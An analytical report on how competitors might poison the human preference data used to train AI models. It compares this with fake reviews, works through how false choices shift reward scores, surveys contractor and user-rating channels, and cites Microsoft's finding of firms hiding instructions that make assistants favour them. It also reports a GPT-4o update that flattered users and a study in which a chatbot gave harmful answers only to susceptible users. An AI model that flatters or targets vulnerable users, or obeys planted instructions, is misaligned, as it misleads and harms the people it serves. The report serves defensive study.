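# How commercial rivalry could corrupt the human feedback that trains AI systems

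## What human feedback is and how false feedback resembles a fake review

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its answers. Someone sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer gathers many such choices and adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones people picked. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and it remains a standard part of how companies build chatbots.

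All of this assumes that people pick the answer they think is better, but a competitor might have reason to give false judgements. Enough of them in the training data could make a rival's system worse, or lead it to say something that helps the competitor. Direct evidence of companies doing this is scarce. There is far more evidence about fake reviews, which firms use to praise their own products and criticize other people's, so anyone studying the AI case has to rely on that evidence. How well it applies depends on how closely a false judgement of an AI answer resembles a fake review.

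### From a choice between answers to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, divides the process into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model, which until then could only continue a text, to answer questions. Second, the developer collects preference data, which record which of several answers a person judged better, or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and uses them to train a reward model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Third, the main model writes batches of answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the main model close to its starting point because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the reward model is accurate only on answers like the ones it learned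 from. Preference tuning is the broader term for any training that adjusts a model to produce the answers people preferred.

Human feedback is simple data. A collection screen may offer a choice between two answers, or a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, though according to Lambert the training kept only which answer was preferred. Public chatbots also collect feedback from their users, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or an occasional side-by-side comparison, and image generators such as Midjourney record which of several pictures a customer selects. Much of the rest comes from annotators, people paid to judge AI answers and usually hired through a contractor. A fairly small contract, at about $500,000, might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard much of the early batches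 because of poor quality.

The chosen answer need not be correct. It only has to be better than the one beside it, and sometimes both are wrong.

AI models now produce many of the judgements in this data, and developers do not publish what share people still provide for their latest systems. But in the September 2026 version of the book, Lambert reports that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests they still rely on it.

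To turn choices into scores, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so roughly 73 people in 100 should pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because the formula depends only on the difference between the scores. In training, the developer already has the choices and looks for the scores that make them most probable.

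If recruits who always pick B replace 10 of the 100 people in the same example, A wins about 66 times, and the gap between the fitted scores shrinks from 1 to about 0.65. The two answers score equally once the false-feedback share (the fraction of the feedback used in training that is false) reaches about 32 per cent. If honest opinion had split 55 to 45, a share of 9 per cent would have been enough. Only experiments can settle how much false feedback it would take in a real system, because a reward model scores many kinds of text and applies what it learned about one answer to similar ones. Still, the arithmetic suggests that a given number of false choices has the most effect where honest people are nearly evenly divided.

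Some methods skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, adjusts the main model directly on the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) needs only one good-or-bad label per answer, so it can train on thumbs ratings without pairing answers.

### What makes feedback false

False feedback means judgements that someone enters to change a model rather than to report which answer they prefer. The definition depends on the person's purpose, so a careless annotator, or one with unusual taste, produces bad data but not false feedback.

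*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes false feedback formally. Each annotator has a true reward function, a rule that assigns a value to every answer, and an honest annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with those values. A strategic annotator chooses according to some other reward function because the resulting model will suit them better. The paper proves that existing methods do not rule this out, and that with one of them a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. The proof relies on a case built for the purpose, so it is not an estimate of what one dishonest annotator usually achieves.

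A later paper, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), narrows the result. If annotators always pick the answer they rank higher, a manipulator can change the direction of a choice but not its apparent strength. RLHF then approaches a strategyproof voting rule, in which no annotator gains by misreporting.

Strategyproofness offers limited protection against competitors. It protects against people who misstate what they want from the model, but it treats whatever they want as legitimate. A competitor's recruit wants the model to fail, so picking the worse answer every time honestly reports their preference, and a strategyproof rule will count it along with everyone else's.

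Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that preferences have no correct answer to check them against, so even someone screening the records by hand cannot reliably tell a false choice from an unusual one. This applies most to tone, style and advice, and less to subjects such as mathematics, where a developer can check automatically whether the preferred answer was correct.

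### Who would want to do it, and to what end

An attacker might try to degrade a rival's model across the board, or make a targeted change so that it says or does one particular thing and otherwise behaves as before. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), draws nearly the same distinction in its classification of attacks on machine learning. It calls indiscriminate attacks availability poisoning and considers them usually detectable, because they lower the performance measures that developers already monitor. The simplest version, entering wrong labels, may also require mislabelling a large share of the data. Targeted poisoning alters a small number of outputs, and NIST describes it as "notoriously challenging to defend against". Most of the research behind these judgements concerns classifiers such as spam filters and image recognisers, so for chatbots they are only reasonable expectations.

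One kind of attacker is an AI developer that wants to harm a competitor. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) models a company that recruits people to use a rival's service and pick outputs that ordinary users would not want. In this scenario, the rival trains its next model on those picks, and over several rounds the model's outputs move further from what its customers like. The paper mentions ChatGPT and Claude, and Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, as examples of services that compete for the same users, not as examples of attacks. A competitor is unusually well placed to carry out such an attack because its own customers have already shown it what people like.

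In their model, the effect of false choices depends on how they correlate with genuine preferences. If the recruits click at random, the rival's system still improves, only more slowly. Improvement is no longer guaranteed when the false choices go against genuine preferences. So an attacker who wants to make a service worse overall can't expect random clicks to do it.

The other attacker is a seller who wants a model to disparage a competing product. Wu and colleagues give the example of a firm in a concentrated market that wants to make its competitor's product appear less preferred. They also consider attackers who promote chosen products so that a system recommends them more often. The same motive exists outside feedback. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) analyses content providers deciding whether to manipulate AI search rankings for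 a competitive advantage.

This seller has no reason to harm the AI developer and, if anything, needs the model to stay good, because a disparaging remark is more effective coming from an assistant that people trust. A competing AI developer could try to make the model worse in general, but might prefer a targeted change, such as making it worse at one profitable task, if general degradation would be too easy to notice.

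### How far the comparison with reviews holds

A fake review is one that someone with a commercial interest writes or buys and presents as a customer's own. The parties correspond to those in the two AI cases as follows.

| In the review market | When one AI developer attacks another | When a seller attacks a competing product |
|---|---|---|
| Seller whose product gets the bad review | Developer of the model under attack | Maker of the competing product |
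| Rival who writes or buys the review | Competing developer | Attacking seller |
| Platform that collects and shows reviews | The developer under attack, which gathers its own feedback | AI developer whose model gives the advice |
| Customer who reads the review | Person choosing or using a chatbot | Person who asks the chatbot what to buy |

False feedback most closely resembles a fake review at the moment it is submitted. In both cases, a stranger submits an opinion that takes little effort to produce, nobody can prove from its content alone that it is insincere, and a competitor profits if others accept it as sincere. What happens to the opinion afterwards is quite different.

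A customer who reads a vague or spiteful review can discount it. Most preference records are never read that way. They go into a calculation, and unless the developer has filtered or weighted them, a false choice counts as much as a sincere one. A single record therefore has little of the influence that one vivid review can have on a hesitant buyer. But a review stays attached to its product, while a reward model generalises, so false choices about some answers can lower the scores of others that no recruit ever saw. Public leaderboards of AI models are an intermediate case, because votes feed a published ranking that customers read. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, warn that providers could manipulate those votes.

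False feedback also harms the platform more directly than a fake review does. A review site is a third party to the dispute between two hotels, so it loses some credibility from a false review but no bookings. An AI developer that collects feedback on its own model is the victim of any false entries, so it has a much more direct reason to look for them. It can also discard data without explaining why to anyone. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never influences a final model, and false feedback could also go unused without its buyer knowing.

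This difference mostly disappears when the attacker sells something else. The AI developer is then a third party, much like the review site, and the maker of the disparaged product loses the most. That firm is worse off than a hotel with a fake one-star review, because the hotel can read the review and complain about it, whereas the product's maker cannot see the feedback and may not know what the chatbot tells people.

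A fake review changes a rating as soon as the platform posts it, so whoever paid for it can check the result the same day. False feedback takes longer, because it has no effect until the developer has trained, tested and released a new version of the model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in roughly the year after its launch in May 2024. At that pace, an attacker would wait weeks or months for a result, and would then struggle to tell the effect of the false feedback from that of other changes.

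Testing also gives the developer a chance to catch the damage, but it did not stop the release of one of those GPT-4o updates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes adding thumbs data from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal, alongside several other changes. The updated model began to flatter people and to endorse their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI's account involves no attacker, and its early assessment was that the changes had combined to cause this behavior. Before the release, automated evaluations had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and started a full rollback on the 28th.

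A crudely degraded model would probably have failed that user trial because people would have disliked it, but a model with a targeted change could have passed. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing that risk for some time. A developer is even less likely to test whether its model has become biased against a particular brand of vacuum cleaner.

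## Finding where a rival could reach the feedback

People's judgements reach AI developers through four main channels. Users rate answers inside a product, annotators judge answers for a contractor, visitors vote on public sites that compare models, and some groups publish preference datasets that anyone can train on. The times in the last column are rough estimates, because developers do not announce when a given record enters training.

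| Channel | Who can add judgements | Identity check | Do developers train on it? | Time until a released model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings inside a product | Anyone with an account | Light, unless something looks suspicious | Yes, by OpenAI's own account | Weeks to months |
| Contractors | People the contractor hires | Hiring and payment records | Yes, on a large scale | Weeks to months after delivery |
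| Public comparison sites | Almost any visitor | Little or none | Anyone can, once a site publishes its votes | Months, if ever |
| Published datasets | Contributors before publication, and anyone who publishes a new set | Up to the publisher | Yes for many open models, unknown for the leading closed ones | Months to years |

### Ratings from ordinary users

Thumbs ratings are the easiest feedback channel for an outsider to contribute to, but developers have good reasons to use them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that user ratings are free for the provider and that training on them serves its commercial interest in keeping people satisfied. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI confirmed that it uses thumbs ratings to shape its models' behaviour.

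That update, of April 2025, is the best public evidence that such ratings can change a released model. OpenAI trains its models with a combination of rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. It believes that adding thumbs ratings, together with the other changes, weakened the primary reward signal, which had held flattery in check. It thinks the ratings probably added to the flattery, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. But it did not publish a test that removed only the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change they caused.

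Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and a slight bias shared by many honest users was enough to cause this. A competitor's recruits would be a tiny fraction of those users and could hardly produce a similar effect across all subjects. But they might supply a large share of the ratings on an obscure product or specialised task that few other people rate.

User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update, because OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people use the new version. The trial therefore relied on the same sort of data as the training and could miss the same problems. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when user tests look good, and said it might add a trial phase in which volunteers give early feedback. These volunteers may well catch odd behaviour, but they could include a competitor's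 staff.

Creating accounts would not be a serious obstacle for a well-funded company. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI labs that were copying Anthropic's Claude models, and describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale or access from an unsupported country (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). The account networks sent their questions through programming interfaces and cloud platforms rather than the chat window where people leave thumbs ratings. Companies can therefore get accounts in bulk, but it is unclear whether they could rate answers on that scale unnoticed.

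A small group of raters can influence a model even when most users rate honestly. Williams and colleagues trained a small chatbot on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers, such as encouragement to go back to a drug. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful answers while treating everyone else properly. These simulated users were gullible rather than hostile, but Williams and colleagues list deliberate misrating among the reasons real feedback might look like this. A competitor's recruits could change a model's behaviour with a few ratings, but the change may show up only in conversations that resemble their own, and the targeted company's other customers might never see it.

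### Judgements bought through contractors

To use this channel, a rival has to get its recruits hired, gain influence over the contractor, or break into the contractor's systems.

Getting hired is harder than opening an account, because the contractor pays its annotators and increasingly wants credentials. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) describes how Scale AI, a large contractor founded in 2016, began with large numbers of people labelling text and images and gradually brought in better-paid specialists with doctorates and nursing degrees. Still, a credential does not guarantee that its holder did the work. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese business-press article, relays unconfirmed accounts of experts vouching for AI-generated data.

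The more realistic worry is that a rival could influence the contractor, since a few contractors serve many competing developers. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on Meta's own advanced models. Fortune (2025) reported that Wang kept a seat on Scale's board. Scale's customers at the time included Meta's competitors Google and OpenAI.

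Google, the largest of them, accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024 and had set aside $200 million for human-annotated data in 2025, according to Reuters figures cited by Verdict. It reportedly decided to leave and started talks with Scale's competitors within days. Microsoft and xAI reportedly looked into pulling back as well. OpenAI's reasons are less clear. Its finance chief first signalled that it would keep working with Scale. Days later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing out the work, but said it had begun doing so before Meta's investment because it needed more specialised data.

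The reported concern was that Meta would learn what its rivals were building, and nobody in these accounts suggests that Scale falsified any judgements. But the same access would help a saboteur, because a contractor knows which subjects a developer is buying judgements on and handles the records before the developer does. Contract terms can restrict what a supplier shares with its owner, but several of these customers reportedly preferred to leave. The risk of losing its largest customer on suspicion alone gives a supplier a strong reason to stay honest.

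OpenAI still shared suppliers with its rivals after leaving Scale. It had come to rely more on newer firms such as Mercor, which also works for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In March 2026 attackers got into Mercor through a tampered piece of open-source software. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, because the breach may have exposed both personal data and the training methods behind leading models. These accounts describe a loss of secrecy, but an intruder who can read preference data may also be able to change it.

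Nvidia has discussed buying a stake in Mercor, which helps it make its own open models, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*. If the deal goes through, another model developer will own part of a supplier that its competitors use. Mercor also wants more Chinese model developers as customers and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

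Founders of Scale AI and of Micro1, another data supplier, have publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's head denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to a Russian news report (Куликова, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). The critics' firms compete with Mercor, so they have a stake in the dispute, which is about copying models rather than false feedback.

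### Public votes and published datasets

The best-known comparison site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. For most of its history, the site has let people vote without an account. False votes there may be easy to cast, but they affect the public ranking first, and a lower ranking does not change the rival's model.

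Votes can still be used in training. In July 2023 the operators published 33,000 conversations from the preceding few months, along with the votes, and they have since released larger sets. Anyone can train on this data. Developers have also tested unreleased models on the site under code names, so false votes could in principle affect which version a company releases. This would work faster than corrupting training data, but the developer has plenty of other evidence about its own models and would have reason to question a result that contradicted all of it.

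A rival who wants to interfere with a published dataset usually has to do it before publication. The annotators who made the roughly 170,000 comparisons Anthropic released in 2022 worked under its direction, so outsiders had little opportunity to interfere. The OpenAssistant project of 2023 was far more open, with over 13,000 volunteers writing and rating conversations. After publication, a rival can no longer alter the original, but hosting sites let almost anyone upload their own dataset, or a modified copy of someone else's, and hope that developers use it.

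Researchers and open-model developers routinely train on such datasets. The leading closed developers do not reveal whether they do. A false record can stay in circulation for years because people copy the files and build new datasets from old ones.

This channel is poorly suited to harming one particular competitor. Everyone who trains on the dataset gets the same false records, possibly including the attacker, while a competitor that buys its own data gets none. The channel better suits a seller who wants as many assistants as possible to favour a product, regardless of who makes them.

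### How much human judgement still enters training

A rival can corrupt human feedback only where a developer still uses it. Developers have replaced some of it with AI judges and, in mathematics and programming, with automatic checks.

Spending on human experts has still grown. Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier, and about 91 per cent of it came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. These figures come from a financial document described in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Mercor pays around two-thirds of its revenue to the lawyers, doctors and other specialists it recruits, which would be about $410 million for those six months. Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*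 (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

These sums are a poor measure of spending on preference data, because much of the money now buys other things. According to 虎嗅网, demand has moved from labelling towards tasks, simulated work environments and the automatic checks that score a model's attempts. Developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or roughly $150 to $440, for one record of how a user worked through something. Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs such environments, in July 2026. 茄子 notes that some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback in some uses. Nobody has published how much of the total still goes on choices between answers.

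Most likely, these choices now make up a smaller part of training and matter most for tone, style and advice, where software cannot check which answer is right. Honest people also disagree more on those subjects, which makes feedback on them easier to sway with false choices.

Automatic checks also depend on people, who write the tasks and the scoring rules. One bad rule can do more harm than one bad choice between two answers, because it affects every answer it scores. Mistakes are common even without malice. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and that 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems examined had substantive faults.

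A developer that gets feedback from a competitor's AI model lets that model's grades determine which behaviour to reward, and the competitor could in theory return misleading grades once it noticed. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, using it as a reward model for training. Anthropic later found that Zhipu and Xiaomi also used Claude to judge answers. It describes blocking requests, banning accounts and making Claude's reasoning less useful for training, but not giving false grades.

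### What firms have done to other firms' AI systems

Most of the documented interference between AI developers is copying. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is ordinary practice when the stronger model's owner agrees. Since February 2026, Anthropic has accused seven labs based in China of covertly distilling Claude. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. According to Anthropic's investigation, when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. The investigation also found that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models and collect the conversations.

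Anthropic is the injured party and also campaigns for the export controls that these findings help to justify, but others have made similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes an advisory that the National Security Agency issued in September 2026 as part of a US government accusation against six Chinese companies.

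If the accusations are right, some developers are willing to break a competitor's rules on an industrial scale and hide who is doing it, and they already have the accounts that a campaign of false ratings would need. But a lab that copies Claude benefits when Claude improves, so making Claude worse would also worsen the data the lab collects. It might want to sabotage a model it had stopped copying, and copying has become harder. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new defences had cut the data copiers obtained by around 90 to 99 per cent.

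Sellers of ordinary products have tried to influence AI assistants too. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts, from 31 companies, to make an assistant remember a business as a trusted source or recommend it first. The companies hid the instructions behind buttons for summarising a page. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Freely available tools made the practice easy to adopt.

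These companies were praising themselves. Microsoft's list of possible harms includes "competitor sabotage", but its example is an invented case in which an assistant keeps recommending one invoicing service over equally good alternatives. The attempts targeted the memory an assistant keeps for one user and did not affect the model's training. Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many worked, though it found that results varied between assistants and that some tricks had stopped working. A seller who can try this easily and see the result at once has less reason to spend months on false feedback, at least until assistants stop following such instructions.

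None of these disclosures contains a confirmed case of a firm entering false feedback to damage a competitor's model. That is only weak evidence that it has not happened. Microsoft was looking at links, and Anthropic's September investigation covered seven kinds of misuse, none of which was feedback manipulation. A developer that did find false ratings could quietly delete them, and would gain little by telling customers that strangers had been able to influence its training data.

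## Judging which rivals would attack: evidence from hotels, restaurants and contests

The best guide to which companies might enter false feedback is how competitors behave in other markets. Researchers have studied hotels, restaurants and designers in online contests, all of whom depend on ratings and can secretly add some of their own. Some attack competitors, though self-praise seems more common.

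### Hotels and their neighbours

The most careful evidence comes from American hotels. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared two websites rather than trying to pick out individual fake reviews, because a competent faker writes something that looks like a real guest's opinion. Anyone with an email address could review a hotel on TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had used the site to book at least one night at the hotel in the previous six months, so a faker had to pay for a room and use a credit card. If hotels were faking reviews, most of the fakes should have been on TripAdvisor.

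For each hotel, Mayzlin and colleagues subtracted the share of one- and two-star reviews on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor. They then checked whether this gap was larger for hotels with another hotel within half a kilometre. They combined the comparison between sites with the comparison between hotels because neither would be enough alone. The average hotel had 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but that might only mean that different people use the two sites. Similarly, hotels with close competitors may simply be better or worse than hotels without them.

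An invented example shows why this works. Suppose 24 per cent of an isolated hotel's TripAdvisor reviews are low, compared with 15 per cent of its Expedia reviews, a gap of 9 points. For a hotel with a neighbour, the figures are 29 and 17 per cent, a gap of 12. Harsher reviewers on TripAdvisor can't explain the extra 3 points, because they rate both hotels. A difference in quality can't explain them either, because a bad hotel should get bad reviews on both sites. The cause must affect TripAdvisor more than Expedia, and hotels with neighbours more than isolated ones, as fake reviews from the hotel next door would.

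The study covered 2,931 hotels in the 25th to 75th largest US cities, leaving out Las Vegas, where many reviews are about the casinos. A market research firm supplied each hotel's location and owner. The owner is often separate from the brand on the sign. A Hampton Inn may belong to the person who runs it or to a company with dozens of hotels under several brands, and guests can rarely tell which.

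Ownership mattered a great deal. The average hotel in the study had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 30 of which gave one or two stars. Adding up the paper's estimates gives the following differences from a hotel with no neighbour.

| The hotel next door | Increase in the share of low ratings | Extra low ratings among 120 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Chain hotel, large owner | Under 0.5 points | Less than 1 |
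| Chain hotel, small owner | 3.0 points | About 4 |
| Independent hotel, small owner | 4.7 points | About 6 |

A hotel beside an independent hotel with a small owner has about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel, equal to a fifth of the usual 30 negative reviews. A chain hotel with a large owner makes almost no difference to its neighbour's ratings.

Self-praise followed a similar pattern. An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had 37 five-star reviews in all.

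Mayzlin and colleagues argue that large owners fake less because getting caught at one hotel can hurt all their others. TripAdvisor reviews each hotel separately, so a fake review can help only one at a time. Archon Hospitality, for example, owned 41 of the hotels studied. If TripAdvisor had caught it faking a review for one of them, the bad publicity and any sanctions could have affected all 41. In Ireland, after an executive asked for favourable reviews of the Lynch Hotel Group's Clare Inn, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and also removed reviews from others in the group, although they did not share a brand name. Employees of a large company also have less personal incentive to fake reviews. They gain little and could get into trouble, whereas an owner who runs a single hotel keeps the extra profit.

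Nobody saw a hotel post a fake review, so the results depend on ruling out other explanations. The main one is that TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would look just like self-praise. This is a problem for the estimates of fake praise, which roughly halved after adjustment for characteristics such as a hotel's age, class and location. Adjusting for unmeasured characteristics might have reduced them further. Different tastes are a much less convincing explanation of the negative reviews, because TripAdvisor's users would have to dislike a hotel more when the hotel next door had a small owner. The evidence for attacks is therefore stronger than the evidence for self-praise.

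The figure of six is uncertain. The extra effect of an independent neighbour was only marginally significant, while the effect of a large owner was clear. Replacing Expedia with a third site, Orbitz, gave similar results, though some effects were smaller. The method measures only differences between kinds of hotel, not the total number of fake reviews on TripAdvisor. The finding about owners is safer to apply to other markets than the exact number.

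### Restaurants on Yelp

Yelp, a review site, uses software to filter out reviews that look suspicious, but the public can still read the filtered reviews. In *Fake It till you make it*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used them as a rough measure of fakery among restaurant reviews. About 16 per cent of restaurant reviews had been filtered, and these were more extreme than the rest, in both directions.

Self-praise and attacks seemed to have different causes. Restaurants were more likely to fake favourable reviews of themselves when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. They were more likely to receive unfavourable fakes when they faced more competition. *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026), a survey of research on the subject, reports that the competitors that matter most are those nearby that offer similar products.

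Chain restaurants faked less than independents, as chain hotels did, but Luca and Zervas point out that chains also benefit less from Yelp. Chains may therefore fake less because they have less to gain, rather than more to lose. The difference matters for AI companies because a famous developer might have little need for fake praise and still gain from damaging a rival, whereas fear of disgrace would discourage both. The hotel study gives some support to fear of disgrace. Large owners seem to fake less even though their size doesn't make each hotel better known, since guests generally don't know that a company owns 41 hotels under several names.

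A filtered review is not necessarily fake. Software can reject an honest diner's odd-looking review and accept a convincing fake, and if it rejects extreme reviews more readily, that would partly explain why filtered reviews are extreme. Luca and Zervas checked their results against businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting, and the main findings held up. But a filtered one-star review could come from a competitor, a former employee or someone who had a terrible dinner.

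### Contests in which competitors rate each other

Online contests offer better evidence about who is responsible, because the organiser knows who gave each rating. Threadless, a T-shirt company, ran weekly design contests in which designers rated each other's entries from zero to five stars. It then printed a few designs, usually among the highest rated, and paid their creators. Designers could not see who gave each rating, but Threadless shared its records with researchers. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) analysed more than 38 million ratings from about 75,000 people between 2001 and 2011.

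Designers did not enter every week, so the same person rated designs both in weeks when they were competing and in weeks when they were not. Each design also received ratings from both competitors and designers with nothing at stake that week. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of rivalry from the harshness of the rater and the quality of the design.

Self-promotion was very common. About three-quarters of entrants rated their own designs, and 97 per cent of those ratings were five stars, while the average rating for other people's work was 1.8. Attacks were much harder to find, and on average competitors were slightly less likely than outsiders to give a design zero stars.

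Weak and strong designers behaved differently, which that average does not show. More skilled designers, as measured by the scores their earlier designs had received, promoted themselves less and gave more zeros to their most skilled competitors, but remained lenient towards people who posed little threat. The effect on a single rating was modest. For two competitors who were both one standard deviation above average in skill, the estimates imply that entering the same contest raised the chance of a zero by just under 2 percentage points. This probably understates the attacks, because the researchers counted only zeros and would have missed a designer who gave one star to a design that deserved four.

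Contest theory suggests why strong competitors do this. Giving your own design five stars helps only you, while giving someone else's design a zero helps everyone else in the contest, so the attacker shares the benefit with competitors who did nothing. A strong designer gets a larger share because they are more likely to win. An attack also does more damage to a strong design, because it has a higher score to lose.

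The likely attackers were small owners in the hotel study and the best designers at Threadless. The risk of exposure could explain the difference, though neither study tested this. Other designers could not see who had given a rating, so a leading designer risked little by giving a competitor zero stars, while a large hotel owner risked public embarrassment across its whole business. The strongest competitors may be the most tempted to attack when attacks are hard to trace, because they have the most to gain, but they also have the most to lose when exposure is likely.

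False feedback on an AI model lies somewhere between the two. It is anonymous to the public, as the Threadless ratings were, and the developer may not know who really owns the accounts that submit it. But a Threadless designer could give a zero alone with one click, while a company would need several people to organise a campaign, and any of them could later reveal it.

### Attacks seem rarer than self-praise

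Evidence from other markets also suggests that firms would rather praise themselves than attack rivals. Sterner reports that fake negative reviews appear less common than fake positive ones. Business owners regard the negative ones as riskier and harder to arrange, and participants in an experiment considered them more immoral. Estimates of the share of reviews that are fake range from 5 to 33 per cent, depending on the site and the method, so nobody knows precisely how many there are of either kind.

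Researchers can also mistake hostile reviews from real customers for sabotage by competitors. Sterner describes a study by Anderson and Simester of an American clothing company that sold only through its own channels. About 5 per cent of its reviews came from people with no record of buying the item. These reviews were more negative than the others and had features that researchers associate with deception, such as irrelevant details and too many exclamation marks. But some of the reviewers were among the company's best customers, which made sabotage unlikely. Anderson and Simester thought they might be upset, want social recognition, or see themselves as unofficial managers of the brand. An AI developer that finds a cluster of hostile ratings should likewise not assume that a competitor is responsible.

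A firm can also hurt its competitors without mentioning them, by posting fake reviews that praise its own products. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) modeled how Amazon's customers respond to reviews and estimated that fake ones shift sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones. A firm that can win customers this way has less need to risk attacking a rival.

Attacks on competitors may even backfire. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, studied 40,570 apps and 58 million reviews from Apple's App Store in China in 2018 and 2019. Apple had filtered out about 10 per cent of the reviews, and the researchers classified 86 per cent of those as manipulated. When the number of manipulated one-star reviews of an app doubled, the app rose by about 68 places in the sales rankings within a week. Doubling the manipulated five-star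 reviews raised it only slightly more, by 82 places. The researchers suggest that customers recognised the hostile reviews as fake and ignored them, while the extra reviews made the app more visible.

An app's growing popularity could also attract attacks rather than result from them. Even if the publicity explanation is right, it probably doesn't apply to preference data, because a model gains no publicity when someone rejects its answers in private.

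More competition does not always lead to more fake reviews either. *Competing with the Sharing Economy*, by Cheng Nie and colleagues, found that hotels attacked each other less when Airbnb arrived as a common competitor. High-end hotels praised themselves more instead, and Skift (2022) reports an estimated 5.6 per cent inflation in self-promoting reviews between 2011 and 2015. Another study, *Win by Hook or Crook?*, found that hotels with more rivals nearby posted less fake praise, especially if they had a good reputation, but that hotels posted more when a rival did.

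Economic theory may explain the mixed results. Yasui and Yoshimoto (2025), in *Oligopoly Competition in Fake Reviews*, modelled firms that can pay to inflate their own ratings. Fierce competition lowers profits, so each extra customer is worth less. Firms then fake less if buyers expect some fakery and discount ratings accordingly. If buyers take ratings at face value, fierce competition can make firms fake more, because a small advantage in the ratings draws many customers away from similar products.

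Their model doesn't cover attacks on competitors, but its distinction between trusting and sceptical buyers is useful here. A reward model trained on unfiltered feedback resembles the trusting buyer, and a developer that filters its data is more like the sceptical one. If the comparison holds, competition between AI companies is more likely to encourage false feedback where developers do little to check it.

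### Which companies fit the pattern

The evidence supports asking whether a possible attacker sells a close substitute for the product it would attack, how much reputation it would lose if exposed, and how hard it would be to submit ratings under a false identity.

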